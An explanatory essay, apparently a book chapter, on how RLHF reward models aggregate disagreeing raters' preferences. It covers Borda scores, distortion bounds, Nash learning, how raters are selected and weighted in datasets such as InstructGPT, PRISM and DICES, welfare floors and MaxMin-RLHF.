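Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50 percent chance of being chosen. If one answer scores 1 point higher, its chance is 73 percent, and if it scores 3 points higher, its chance is 95 percent. The loss on one recorded choice is ln(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))), and training minimizes the sum of these losses. Every label has equal weight, so people who label more have more influence.

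The formula describes a single set of preferences with random error. When Ana prefers one answer and Ben prefers the other, the fit treats their disagreement as noise around a shared opinion.

In the third step, if training works perfectly, an answer's probability becomes proportional to its original probability times e^(k·r), where k sets how strongly the developers push toward high scores. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, leads to the same result in theory.

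### Why the reward follows the Borda score

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show which voting rule the fit applies when raters disagree. Suppose the developers have unlimited data and the reward model can give each answer any score. Let P(y over z) be the actual share of raters who prefer y. A small increase in r(y) changes the average loss in proportion to

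E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)],

where E_z is the average over answers z drawn at random from those in the comparisons. At the minimum this must be zero for every y, so

E_z[P(y over z)] = E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))].

The left side is the Borda score of y, the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer. Rewards and Borda scores therefore rank the answers in the same order. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections in the 18th century. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved the result for RLHF with a penalty on large rewards.

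Suppose 100 raters compare answers A, B and C, where C is a clumsier wording of B. Fifty-five rank them A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. A beats a random alternative 55 percent of the time, B 72.5 percent and C 22.5 percent. B therefore gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to B. The best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C, which imply that only 37 percent of raters would choose A over B.

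If the developers had left out C, A would have won by 55 to 45. B comes first only because a worse version of it is in the data. This matters for chatbots because they produce many variants of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a corrected loss that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies. Its guarantee assumes that raters barely distinguish between near-copies, so it doesn't apply here, where all 100 raters prefer B to C. Halving the weights of B and C would shrink B's lead but not remove it.

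Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters always choose the answer they like more, an answer's Borda score is also its average percentile across the raters' own rankings. Borda is then utilitarian if each rater's well-being is the answer's percentile in their ranking. Every rater gets a scale of the same length, whether the choice matters enormously to them or hardly at all, and nobody gets extra weight for being badly off.

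Many developers collect several labels for each pair and, as routine data cleaning, keep only the majority's choice before fitting the reward. Each P(y over z) then becomes 0 or 1, and the Borda score becomes the share of head-to-head contests that an answer wins. Ranking answers by this share is Copeland's rule. In the example, A wins both of its contests, B wins one and C wins none, so switching from Borda to Copeland changes the highest-reward answer to A.

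### A mild majority and a strong minority

Neither rule is utilitarian, because neither measures how much people care. Aouad and colleagues give an example in which 70 percent of raters prefer y by 1 unit of utility and 30 percent prefer the alternative by 3 units. If each rater chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities, the share of choices that go to y is

0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−3) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526.

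The average difference in utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so a utilitarian would choose the alternative, but the pooled labels give y a reward about 0.10 higher. If the minority preferred the alternative by 10 units, the average difference would be −2.3, yet y would still receive 51.2 percent of the choices, because the minority can at most choose the alternative every time.

Training can turn this small lead into near certainty. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives y 74 percent of the time at k = 10 and 99 percent at k = 50.

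Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more realistic case. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less. The majority gains a little, while some students never learn how they could afford college.

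Aouad and colleagues work out the implied weights for the special case where the differences between the answers in each pair follow a bell curve. The pooled reward is then proportional to a weighted average of the raters' utilities, and each rater's weight is the average variance of their choices. That variance is 0.197 for a rater who prefers one answer by 1 unit and 0.045 for a rater who prefers it by 3. Raters with strong preferences therefore count for less per unit of utility.

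This weighting does not depend on who is worse off. The labels would look the same whether the minority with strong preferences were poor students or rich enthusiasts. The calculation also assumes that consistent choices reveal strong preferences. A rater who always picks the same answer may have a lot at stake, or may just be more careful or stubborn than the others.

### What the choices can't reveal

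A better formula can't fully solve the problem, because populations with different utilities can make identical choices. The table shows two possible sets of utilities for the 100 raters who compared A, B and C.

| Population | Raters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 45 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | Average | **0.91** | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 55 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 45 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
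| 2 | Average | 0.55 | **0.95** | 0.85 |

The rankings are the same in both populations, so anyone who sees only the choices must rank the answers the same way in both. But A has the highest average utility in the first population and the lowest in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that always draws the same conclusion from the same comparisons will, for some population, rank answers differently from average utility. They also show that the pooled reward can differ from average utility even when the majority agrees with average utility on every pair. This happens in the first population, where the pooled reward puts B first.

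Random errors in people's choices help a little in measuring how strong their preferences are, because people make more errors when they care less. Developers could estimate the strength of one person's preferences from many repeated choices, but pooling choices across people destroys much of this information. The 52.6 percent in the earlier example could also come from a population in which everyone prefers y by 0.10, and y would then be the right choice. Halpern and colleagues note that only a straight-line relation between the difference in utility and the chance of choosing an answer would avoid this ambiguity.

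Adding concern for the badly served is even harder. Suppose one answer gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, maximin and any prioritarian rule rank the first answer higher. If each rater makes one comparison, the choices split evenly, just as they would if everybody were indifferent.

A second comparison from the same rater can separate these cases. Suppose each rater compares the same two styles of answer on two similar prompts. Indifferent raters choose the same style on both prompts half the time. If some raters prefer one style by 3 units and the rest prefer the other by 3 units, each rater chooses the same style on both prompts about 91 percent of the time.

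*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each rater's utility for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, using that rater's own weights, and that developers can ask about any combination of features. Under these assumptions, one comparison per rater is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility, but not to measure how widely people's utilities vary. Developers can learn the whole distribution of preferences from two comparisons per rater, or from one if raters also say whether their preference is strong.

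The positive result for a single comparison is compatible with the impossibility proofs because Ge and colleagues scale every rater's list of weights to the same length. This scaling treats all raters as caring equally overall, an assumption about interpersonal comparability that does not hold in the 70/30 example.

They also suggest that developers who collect two labels per rater could maximize average utility minus α times the standard deviation. Suppose two people start out equally well off, and one gains while the other stays the same. If α is above 1, the score falls, so the objective isn't prioritarian and is open to Parfit's levelling down objection.

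Developers often discard the information about who gave which label, which rules out using pairs of labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to work without this information by training a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores. They used a public dataset from Anthropic in which half of the labels mark the more helpful answer and half mark the less harmful one. They then tested the model on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

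Ordinary reward models scored the harmful answer higher 52.4 percent of the time after training on helpfulness labels, 3.7 percent after training on harmlessness labels and 25.1 percent after training on both. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its estimated range lowered the 25.1 percent to 13.4 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. Estimating the range requires assuming that the scores of two answers vary independently, because single comparisons can't establish the range on their own.

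### How much average utility can pooling lose?

Developers who can't find the best answer may still find one that is nearly as good. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible loss with a ratio called distortion. It is the highest average utility any policy could reach divided by the average utility of the trained policy, for the population where that ratio is largest. A method with a distortion of 2 can lose half of the attainable utility.

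They put every utility between 0 and 1 and assume that each rater chooses y over z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))). A larger β means more reliable choices. If each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, RLHF has a distortion of at most the square of this number. The second column shows how often a rater picks an answer with utility 1 over an answer with utility 0.

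| β | Picks the better answer | Lowest possible guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When β is large, the worst case for RLHF is at least about β, which is about twice the best guarantee any method can give. The worst case gets worse as raters become more reliable, because they make fewer of the mistakes that reveal how much they care.

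The proof for the lowest possible guarantee uses a population that looks indifferent. With β = 5, suppose 2.5 percent of people get a utility of 1 from answer a and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets 0.01 from each of the other answers and nothing from a. Answer a then has an average utility of about 0.025 and the others about 0.010, but every comparison splits almost exactly in half. Adjusting the proportions slightly makes the data equivalent to fair coin flips, so no method can tell which answer is a.

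The ratio makes the loss in this case look large, but it is only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Distortion, like Nash welfare, requires a meaningful zero. The loss can also be large in absolute terms. Suppose 39 percent of people get 1 from a and nothing from b, while 61 percent get 0.3 from b and nothing from a. With β = 5, b wins just over half of the comparisons, even though its average utility is 0.18, compared with 0.39 for a.

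Asking each rater for more labels doesn't improve the guarantee for RLHF, because it ignores which labels came from the same person.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Gölz and colleagues show that a different method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee. It doesn't use reward scores and instead treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy produces an answer, and the one whose answer raters prefer wins. The goal is a policy that wins at least half the time against any opponent. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no single answer can do this, so the policy chooses among them at random.

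The name refers to the Nash equilibrium of a game, not to Nash welfare. The policy is also described as a "maximin" strategy, but the minimum is over opponents, so the method gives no priority to the worst-off person.

Let U be the average utility of the trained policy, U* the highest attainable average, and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β. Against the best policy, the trained policy's win rate can exceed one half by at most β(U/4 − ℓU*). The trained policy wins at least half the time, so this quantity can't be negative. Therefore U*/U ≤ 1/(4ℓ), which is the lowest ratio that can be guaranteed. RLHF has a weaker bound because the Borda score compares each answer with the average alternative instead of the best one, so the proof needs the same approximation twice.

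Nash learning has a better guarantee than RLHF, but it doesn't always choose a better answer. In the 70/30 example, it also chooses y, because y wins 52.6 percent of the comparisons. In the table of two populations, it chooses A both times because A beats both rivals. A is the best answer in the first population but the worst in the second, where RLHF's choice of B would be right.

The gap between the methods can grow when the trained model has to stay close to the original. Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve a popular answer c that the original model almost never gives. The reward model then learns mostly how answers a and b fare against c, and it can rank a and b in the wrong order. Training can't make c common without moving the model too far from the original, so in practice the choice is between a and b. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially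 with β in such cases, while the bound for Nash learning stays the same.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the original model gives. When there is no mismatch, the version of RLHF they study, which limits extreme rewards, has distortion within a constant factor of the best possible. Developers who collect comparisons of their own model's answers therefore face less risk of this loss than those who reuse labels collected for another model.

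Public leaderboards can have the same problem. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, ranked models using a Bradley–Terry fit. Gölz and colleagues note that the top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than another on the list. The ranking also depends on which models are paired, and the site showed new and highly ranked models more often.

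All these bounds assume that everyone gets the same policy. Suppose half the users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, and the other half get the reverse. Any single policy gives an average of 0.5, but the average can reach 1 if the answer can depend on which half a user belongs to. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to this situation. Their method meets the optimal bound for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap, with each group's result measured against the best single policy for that group.

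They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The method requires the chatbot to know which groups each user belongs to. Coffee is also an easy case, because one person's choice of coffee doesn't harm anyone else.

### Ranking against a unanimous preference

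The Borda result assumed that the reward model could give each answer any score. A real reward model has to score new answers too, so it relies on features that many answers share. Halpern and colleagues report that this can violate unanimity, meaning that the reward model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other. Researchers have proved this for rewards that are weighted sums of features, and for a wide range of losses that includes Bradley–Terry.

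Suppose the reward is θ₁ × formality + θ₂ × accuracy. Sixty percent of raters like formal answers and 40 percent like informal ones. They all like accuracy too, but care about it much less than formality. In half of the comparisons, the answers differ only in formality, by 1 point. In the other half, one answer is 2 points higher in both formality and accuracy. The more formal answer wins 60 percent of the time in both halves.

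A 60 percent win rate corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The first half of the data therefore gives θ₁ = 0.405. The second half gives 2θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 0.405, so θ₂ = −0.203, and the reward model penalizes accuracy, which every rater likes. Doubling the difference in formality didn't raise the win rate, and the formula can fit that result only by lowering the value of accuracy. If one comparison in 100 tested a 1-point difference in accuracy alone, and every rater chose the more accurate answer, θ₂ would still be about −0.15.

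A reward model that does this is not a utilitarian or prioritarian welfare function, or any other that respects the Pareto principle. The theorem shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it does. Large neural networks are much more flexible than a sum of two features, although later work extended the result to some richer reward models.

### The sign estimator

In 2025, Aouad and colleagues proposed the sign estimator, which replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a count of disagreements between the reward's rankings and the raters' choices. It selects the reward with the fewest disagreements, regardless of the size of the score differences. In the example with formality and accuracy, it would give accuracy a positive value once the data included a few of the unanimous comparisons.

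Aouad and colleagues prove that the sign estimator recovers the ranking by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for every person who likes an answer 2 units more than average, another likes it 2 units less than average. The majority's choice on each pair then has the higher average utility. But the 70/30 example they use to motivate their method isn't symmetric, because the majority is 1.2 units above the average difference and the minority is 2.8 units below it. The sign estimator would also rank y higher in this example, because y wins 52.6 percent of the comparisons.

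Their experiment used 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The language model GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer over another, for 43,834 pairs of answers. The researchers fitted utilities to these probabilities and treated those utilities as the true ones. Standard RLHF disagreed with average utility on about 12 percent of pairs, while the sign estimator disagreed on about 8 percent, even though the simulated population wasn't symmetric. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorted raters into two, three or five groups.

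The test shows that the method can recover average utility better when raters behave as Bradley–Terry assumes, but it can't show that the fitted utilities measure anyone's well-being. The estimator also converges slowly, since halving the error takes roughly eight times as much data in the theoretical bound.

### The case for pooling

Pooling works well when raters mostly agree, as they do on many tasks. If nearly everyone prefers working code to broken code, the Borda score, the majority's choice and average utility all favour the same answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda and average utility also agree even when people differ, provided that their differences follow the same pattern for every answer and are independent between answers. That condition is plausible for small differences in taste, but it fails for the Pell Grant because one kind of answer matters enormously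 to a particular group.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* is similarly favourable to RLHF, concluding that diverse preferences alone don't usually make it fail. Its theorems concern average utility, so they are more reassuring to a utilitarian than to someone who worries about the worst-served users.

When raters disagree, the Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. For a chatbot that gives millions of people the same answer, that may be a better aim than satisfying a bare majority. But Borda can also rank a bland answer that nobody objects to above one that many people would find far more useful.

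Giving little weight to strong preferences can also be a safeguard. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A small group might care intensely about seeing its opponents insulted, and a plain sum of utilities would count that desire in full. But the student who needs to hear about the grant also gets little weight, and the labels don't distinguish the two cases.

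A method that gave more weight to strong feelings would encourage raters to exaggerate them. Borda limits how much anyone can gain by exaggerating, since each comparison is one vote, but raters can still gain by lying. In the example with A, B and C, the 55 raters who like A best could claim to prefer C to B. B's Borda score would then fall from 72.5 to 45 percent, and A would win with 55 percent.

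## Choosing the raters

When a model is trained on pooled labels, raters who supply more labels have more influence on it. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that, under some simplifying assumptions, such a model affects everyone's expected well-being exactly as a lottery over raters would. For each query, the lottery draws a rater with probability equal to that rater's share of the labels, then gives the answer the rater would choose.

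### A lottery among raters

Like Ge and colleagues' analysis, the result assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. It also requires that the reward model use the same features and that the training queries come in the same proportions as the queries users will send.

Suppose each query offers two answers, which differ by d in some feature. Let m be the share of labels that favour the first answer, and s the trained model's chance of giving it. When the Bradley–Terry loss is as low as possible,

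average over queries of (m − s) × d = 0

for every feature. The model can misjudge individual queries, but it delivers the same average amount of each feature as the raters' choices would. Utility depends only on those amounts, so everyone can expect the same utility from the model as from the lottery. This includes people who never rated anything.

For example, suppose answers differ only in how many examples they contain. On half of the queries, one answer has 1 more example than the other, and raters choose it 80 percent of the time. On the other half, one answer has 3 more, and raters choose it 70 percent of the time. The fitted model gives the answer with more examples about 60 percent of the time in the first case and 77 percent in the second, so it is wrong about the raters in both. But over one query of each kind, the raters' choices contain on average 0.80 + 2.10 = 2.90 extra examples,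 and so do the model's answers (0.60 + 2.30).

The lottery describes a model whose developers don't push it hard toward high scores. It is the k = 1 case of the earlier formula for the trained model, when the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. If 60 percent of the labels favour one answer, the trained model gives that answer 60 percent of the time. At k = 10, the trained model gives it 98 percent of the time, so raters in the minority almost never get the answer they prefer.

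If raters always choose the answer they like better, the lottery gives them no reason to lie, because a false label only makes an answer they like less more likely. Lying about B and C could help answer A win because the system in that example always gives the top-scoring answer. But if raters' choices are partly random, a rater can still gain by choosing more consistently than their real preferences would lead them to.

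### One busy rater

Suppose ten raters label 1,000 comparisons between a short answer and a detailed one. One rater labels 550 of them and always chooses the short answer. The other nine label 50 each and always choose the detailed one. The lottery gives the short answer 55 percent of the time, although nine of the ten raters prefer the detailed one. At k = 10, the model gives the short answer 88 percent of the time.

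Developers can correct this by weighting each label by one over the number of labels its rater supplied. The busy rater's labels then have a total weight of 550 × 1/550 = 1, and each other rater's labels also have a total weight of 50 × 1/50 = 1. The short answer's share falls to 10 percent. As with phones, equal weights reduce statistical precision. Weighting raters equally makes the 1,000 labels only as precise as 550 equally weighted ones.

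The case for equal weights is stronger for raters than it was for keyboard users, because a paid rater who labels more comparisons has worked longer hours but, unlike a heavy keyboard user, has no more occasions to be harmed.

The correction works less well if raters label different kinds of queries. Suppose the busy rater's 550 comparisons include all 200 that concern medicine. That rater's preferences alone still decide the medical queries. The new weights also cut medicine's share of the data from 20 percent to less than 4 percent. If 20 percent of users' queries are medical, the training data no longer match what users ask.

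### InstructGPT's hidden weights

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model that follows instructions, many routine choices determined how much different people counted in the average. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Companies today may work very differently, but they have to make many of the same choices.

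Applicants took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text and ranked answers. The researchers compared the results with their own labels and used a rough cutoff of 75 percent agreement. Applicants also wrote sample answers and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. A test like this removes careless applicants, but it also removes careful ones who see things differently from the researchers. If a third of the applicants shared an outlook that made them agree with the researchers only 65 percent of the time, a strict cutoff would reduce that group's weight from a third to zero.

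The contractors who passed were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest nationalities, at 22 percent each. The team also hired a second group from the same companies without a screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, so the screening may not have mattered much for that comparison. This result can't show what people who didn't work for those companies would have preferred.

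Other rules determined whose tasks counted. The researchers used at most 200 prompts from any one customer. The average customer contributed 5.35 prompts to the reward model's training data, so a customer at the limit could still have about 37 times the average weight. The cap did not limit how many labels one contractor supplied. Contractors also wrote a fifth of the reward model's training prompts, which gave weight to tasks they had made up.

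For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking four answers produces 6 pairs, and ranking nine produces 36. If every pair counted equally, the longer ranking would have six times the weight of the shorter one. The researchers divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs, so every ranking counted equally. They kept each prompt's pairs together to prevent overfitting and save computation, but dividing the loss also makes a contractor's influence depend on how many prompts they ranked, not how many answers they ranked per prompt.

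To save money, the researchers assigned most comparisons to one contractor each. That contractor's view got all the weight, and any disagreement stayed hidden. Where the researchers did measure agreement, two of the main contractors agreed 72.6 percent of the time. This could mean that every comparison split the contractors about 84 to 16, or that they were unanimous on 45 percent of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest. In either case, the agreement rate doesn't show whether the same contractors were repeatedly on the losing side.

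The researchers influenced every label through their instructions. They told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same contractors could favour different answers at the two stages. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and say the model reflects the preferences of the researchers and OpenAI's customers as well as those of the contractors.

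### Changing the sample

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited a much broader pool of 1,500 people from 75 countries. They asked each person to hold six conversations with chatbots and rate the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Because the number of conversations was fixed, no one could supply most of the data. But the American and British samples had quotas of at least 300 people each, so those countries get roughly 40 percent of the weight if the data are pooled without reweighting. They have only about 5 percent of the world's population. All participants spoke English and came from the crowdwork site Prolific.

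The participants' location affected the rankings of the 21 models. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, while Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among African participants. These models are long out of date, but current models could show similar differences. Participants also wrote their own prompts, and different people raised different topics. Older people, for instance, asked more about elections and travel. When raters write their own prompts, the choice of raters therefore affects how much each topic counts, as well as whose opinions count.

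The researchers then tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They drew samples of different sizes, selected the model each sample rated highest on average, and measured how the whole population and various groups rated that model. In the US data, small samples tended to choose worse models than large samples did. Samples of 100 men also chose worse models for the population than representative samples of 100 people did.

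Samples of 100 white people did better for the US population on average than representative samples of the same size, but they left non-white people worse off. This can happen when the overall difference is too small to detect reliably with a small sample. Suppose 70 percent of a population is white. White people rate model A 10 points above model B on average, while everyone else rates it 15 points below. A's overall lead is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 points. If the difference between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 25 points within each group, A wins in only about 82 percent of representative samples of 100. In samples of 100 white people, A leads by 10 points on average and almost always wins.

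The all-white sample therefore gives the population a higher expected average, and a utilitarian who looked only at that average would prefer it. A larger representative sample would lead to A nearly as reliably, so the utilitarian doesn't need to exclude anyone. But non-white people would do just as badly, because the chosen model would be the same.

No single model could satisfy most people in the US sample. The most popular one had only a 45 percent chance of getting a participant's highest rating when shown with three other randomly chosen models. Averaging the ratings also treats a point on the slider as meaning the same to everyone. Kirk and colleagues chose the slider because it can show how strongly people feel, but accept that its scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

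In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) avoided unequal workloads by having every rater judge the safety of the same 350 conversations. They recruited 123 people in the United States and aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity. This gives members of small groups more weight than a census-based sample would. White people are a majority of the US population but made up only 25 of the 104 raters whose labels the researchers kept.

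The researchers removed the other 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The rule against identical labels is sensible, but it could also exclude someone who sincerely thought all the conversations were safe.

### Expertise or representation

The right pool of raters depends on whether their labels are votes or judgments. A vote expresses what the rater wants, so a rater's share of the labels is a welfare weight. A judgment is a guess about a fact or about what somebody else wants, so its weight should depend on how often the rater is right. InstructGPT's contractors mostly made judgments, because the researchers asked them to work out what the customer who wrote the prompt intended. A small, unrepresentative team could do that well, but it could also misread customers whose lives are unlike those of its members.

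When there is a right answer, expertise matters more than representation. If raters make independent errors and two possible answers are equally likely to be right beforehand, the best weight for someone who is right with probability a is proportional to ln(a/(1 − a)). An expert who is right 90 percent of the time should then get about 5.4 times the weight of someone who is right 60 percent of the time. These weights depend on accuracy, not on whose welfare matters more. People also largely agree that they want accurate answers. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, average ratings for the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers were between 86 and 89 out of 100. Participants gave an average rating of 54 when asked whether a model should reflect their values, and they disagreed much more.

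Safety labels mix facts and values. In the DICES data, the experts and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34 percent of the 350 conversations. In 30 percent of conversations, the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and the reverse happened in only 4 percent. Replacing the experts with the crowd would change about 105 labels from unsafe to safe and about 14 from safe to unsafe. The experts may have noticed medical misinformation or veiled threats that the crowd missed. But they also write the guidelines for raters, so some of the difference may reflect a stricter company policy. Their expertise is a good reason to defer to them on whether a medical claim is false, but a weaker reason to defer to them on whether a joke is offensive.

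If the aim is to serve users, the developers have to decide whether to count each person or each conversation equally, as with keyboards. Feedback buttons also weight people by how often they click. Suppose Ana has 90 conversations and clicks a button after 2 percent of them, while Ben has 10 and clicks after 20 percent. Ana supplies 1.8 clicks on average and Ben 2, so their influence is nearly equal, but only because Ben clicks at ten times Ana's rate. If people click mainly when they are annoyed, their weight also rises as the model serves them worse. This looks prioritarian, but it leaves out anyone who quits without clicking.

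Volunteers can also produce different rankings from recruited participants. Kirk and colleagues compared the rankings from PRISM's recruited participants with those from Chatbot Arena's volunteers. OpenAI's GPT models ranked lower in PRISM, and some open models ranked higher. The difference may come from the people or from the topics, since Chatbot Arena had more coding questions and PRISM had more questions about controversial subjects.

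Representing everyone affected is harder still, because many of them never use the chatbot. If a landlord asks for help with an eviction letter, the tenant has more at stake, but a pool of raters that perfectly represented users would give that tenant no weight as a tenant. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. This makes sense, but it requires deciding who is affected by each type of query, which can't be determined by randomly sampling the public.

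### People who are always outvoted

A representative sample gives each person in the chosen population an equal chance of becoming a rater. This weights people equally, which is no more neutral than weighting them unequally, and it doesn't help a minority that loses every vote. Even in the balanced DICES pool, if all 21 Asian raters and all 23 Black raters found a conversation unsafe but nobody else did, a majority vote would label it safe, by 60 to 44.

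Suppose a chatbot's answers can be short or detailed, and formal or informal. Nine people in ten prefer detailed answers by 1 unit of utility and formal answers by 0.2. The tenth prefers short answers and informal answers by 1 unit each. The table compares three ways of choosing the answers. It gives each person's total gain over one query about length and one about tone, compared with choosing by coin flip.

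| Rule | Each of the nine | The tenth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 0.60 | −1.00 | 0.44 |
| Draw a rater for each query | 0.48 | −0.80 | 0.35 |
| Detailed but informal answers | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

Following the majority is also the utilitarian choice here, but the tenth person would be better off with random answers. A larger representative sample would have the same nine-to-one split. Giving people like the tenth person more labels on everything wouldn't produce the compromise in the last row either, because whichever group has more than half of the weight wins on both length and tone. They would need extra weight on tone alone, the kind of adjustment Ouyang and colleagues suggest.

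Being outvoted matters less to people who find the winning answer acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to accept or reject each answer separately instead of choosing a favourite. Three participants judged the three answers to each of 107 prompts. On 79 percent of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, so keeping only one answer would discard another that most raters accepted. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

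The researchers argue that discarded answers often express coherent local or cultural views. Their written examples support this better than the 79 percent figure does. Participants accepted 65 percent of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. But the study shows that asking people for a single favourite can make them seem more opposed than they are.

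### A floor on individual welfare

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether a model can protect each person directly. They used Community Alignment, a dataset with over 200,000 comparisons by more than 3,000 people in five countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the dataset and argues that standard ways of collecting labels can't reveal some preferences. It treats learning diverse preferences as an intermediate step and doesn't recommend that models satisfy all of them.

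The test used the 2,387 people who had supplied at least 20 comparisons, so at least a fifth of the original raters had no weight. The researchers described each answer by 15 features and estimated each person's preferences from that person's own choices. They calculated how much everyone would gain or lose compared with choosing between the answers at random.

Training the model on pooled labels left some people worse off than random answers would have. So did the utilitarian optimum and a lottery that gave every person an equal chance. Equal weights therefore did not protect everyone. The equal lottery also gave up 26 percent of the utilitarian optimum's average gain.

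The researchers next maximized average utility while keeping everyone's welfare at or above a set floor. The average fell further as they raised the floor toward zero, the level of random answers, and most of the drop came from protecting a small number of people. In the example with ten people, a floor of zero selects the detailed but informal answers, which lowers the average from 0.44 to 0.36. A planner with no floor would make the same choice if they counted the tenth person between 1.8 and 9 times as much as each of the others.

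A floor of zero is easier to justify than most welfare rules because it relies less on comparing utility between people. Doubling one person's utility scale doesn't change whether that person does better than under random answers. But the average still depends on everyone's scale. Here the scales come from how consistently people choose, which is an unreliable guide to how much they care.

The floor also depends on accurate estimates for each individual, which are hard to get. Raters supplied about 57 comparisons each on average, and the researchers had to fit 15 preferences per person. When they estimated how much each person's participation affected everyone else from two random halves of the data, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39. With thousands of people, some will seem badly off by chance, and the floor gives those people extra weight. A floor set for groups would rest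 on more reliable estimates, but it would no longer protect each person.

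## Reward training with a stated welfare function

Before training a model, developers can write down a welfare rule, such as a floor on each person's welfare. Researchers have also built maximin, Nash welfare and the plain sum into language model training. They estimate a separate reward for each group or person, then combine the rewards with a stated formula. Ordinary RLHF fits one reward to everybody's choices, so how those choices are combined depends on the fitting method.

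### Why one reward fails divided groups

Suppose 80 percent of raters choose answer X over answer Y 90 percent of the time, while the other 20 percent choose X only 10 percent of the time. The pooled choices favour X 74 percent of the time. A reward model that fits this pooled rate is off by 16 percentage points for the majority and 64 for the minority.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a general version. If group u supplies a share ηᵤ of the choices, then

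distance between the pooled reward and group u's own reward ≥ ε(1 − ηᵤ) / 4D.

D limits the size of the features the reward uses, and ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With two groups, ε is the difference between their choice probabilities, 0.8 in the example. The bound is higher for groups that are smaller or more distinctive. A second theorem gives a similar lower bound on how far the trained language model falls short of the best model for that group alone.

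If two groups want different things, any single model falls short for at least one of them. MaxMin-RLHF presents this as an impossibility result for single-reward RLHF, but it also applies to a model trained with the paper's own method. A welfare function can only change how the groups share the shortfall.

### Raising the lowest reward

MaxMin-RLHF first sorts the raters into groups and then trains the language model:

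1. The developers choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. The algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that gives that rater's recorded choices the highest probability.
3. It refits each reward model to the choices of its own raters, then repeats steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
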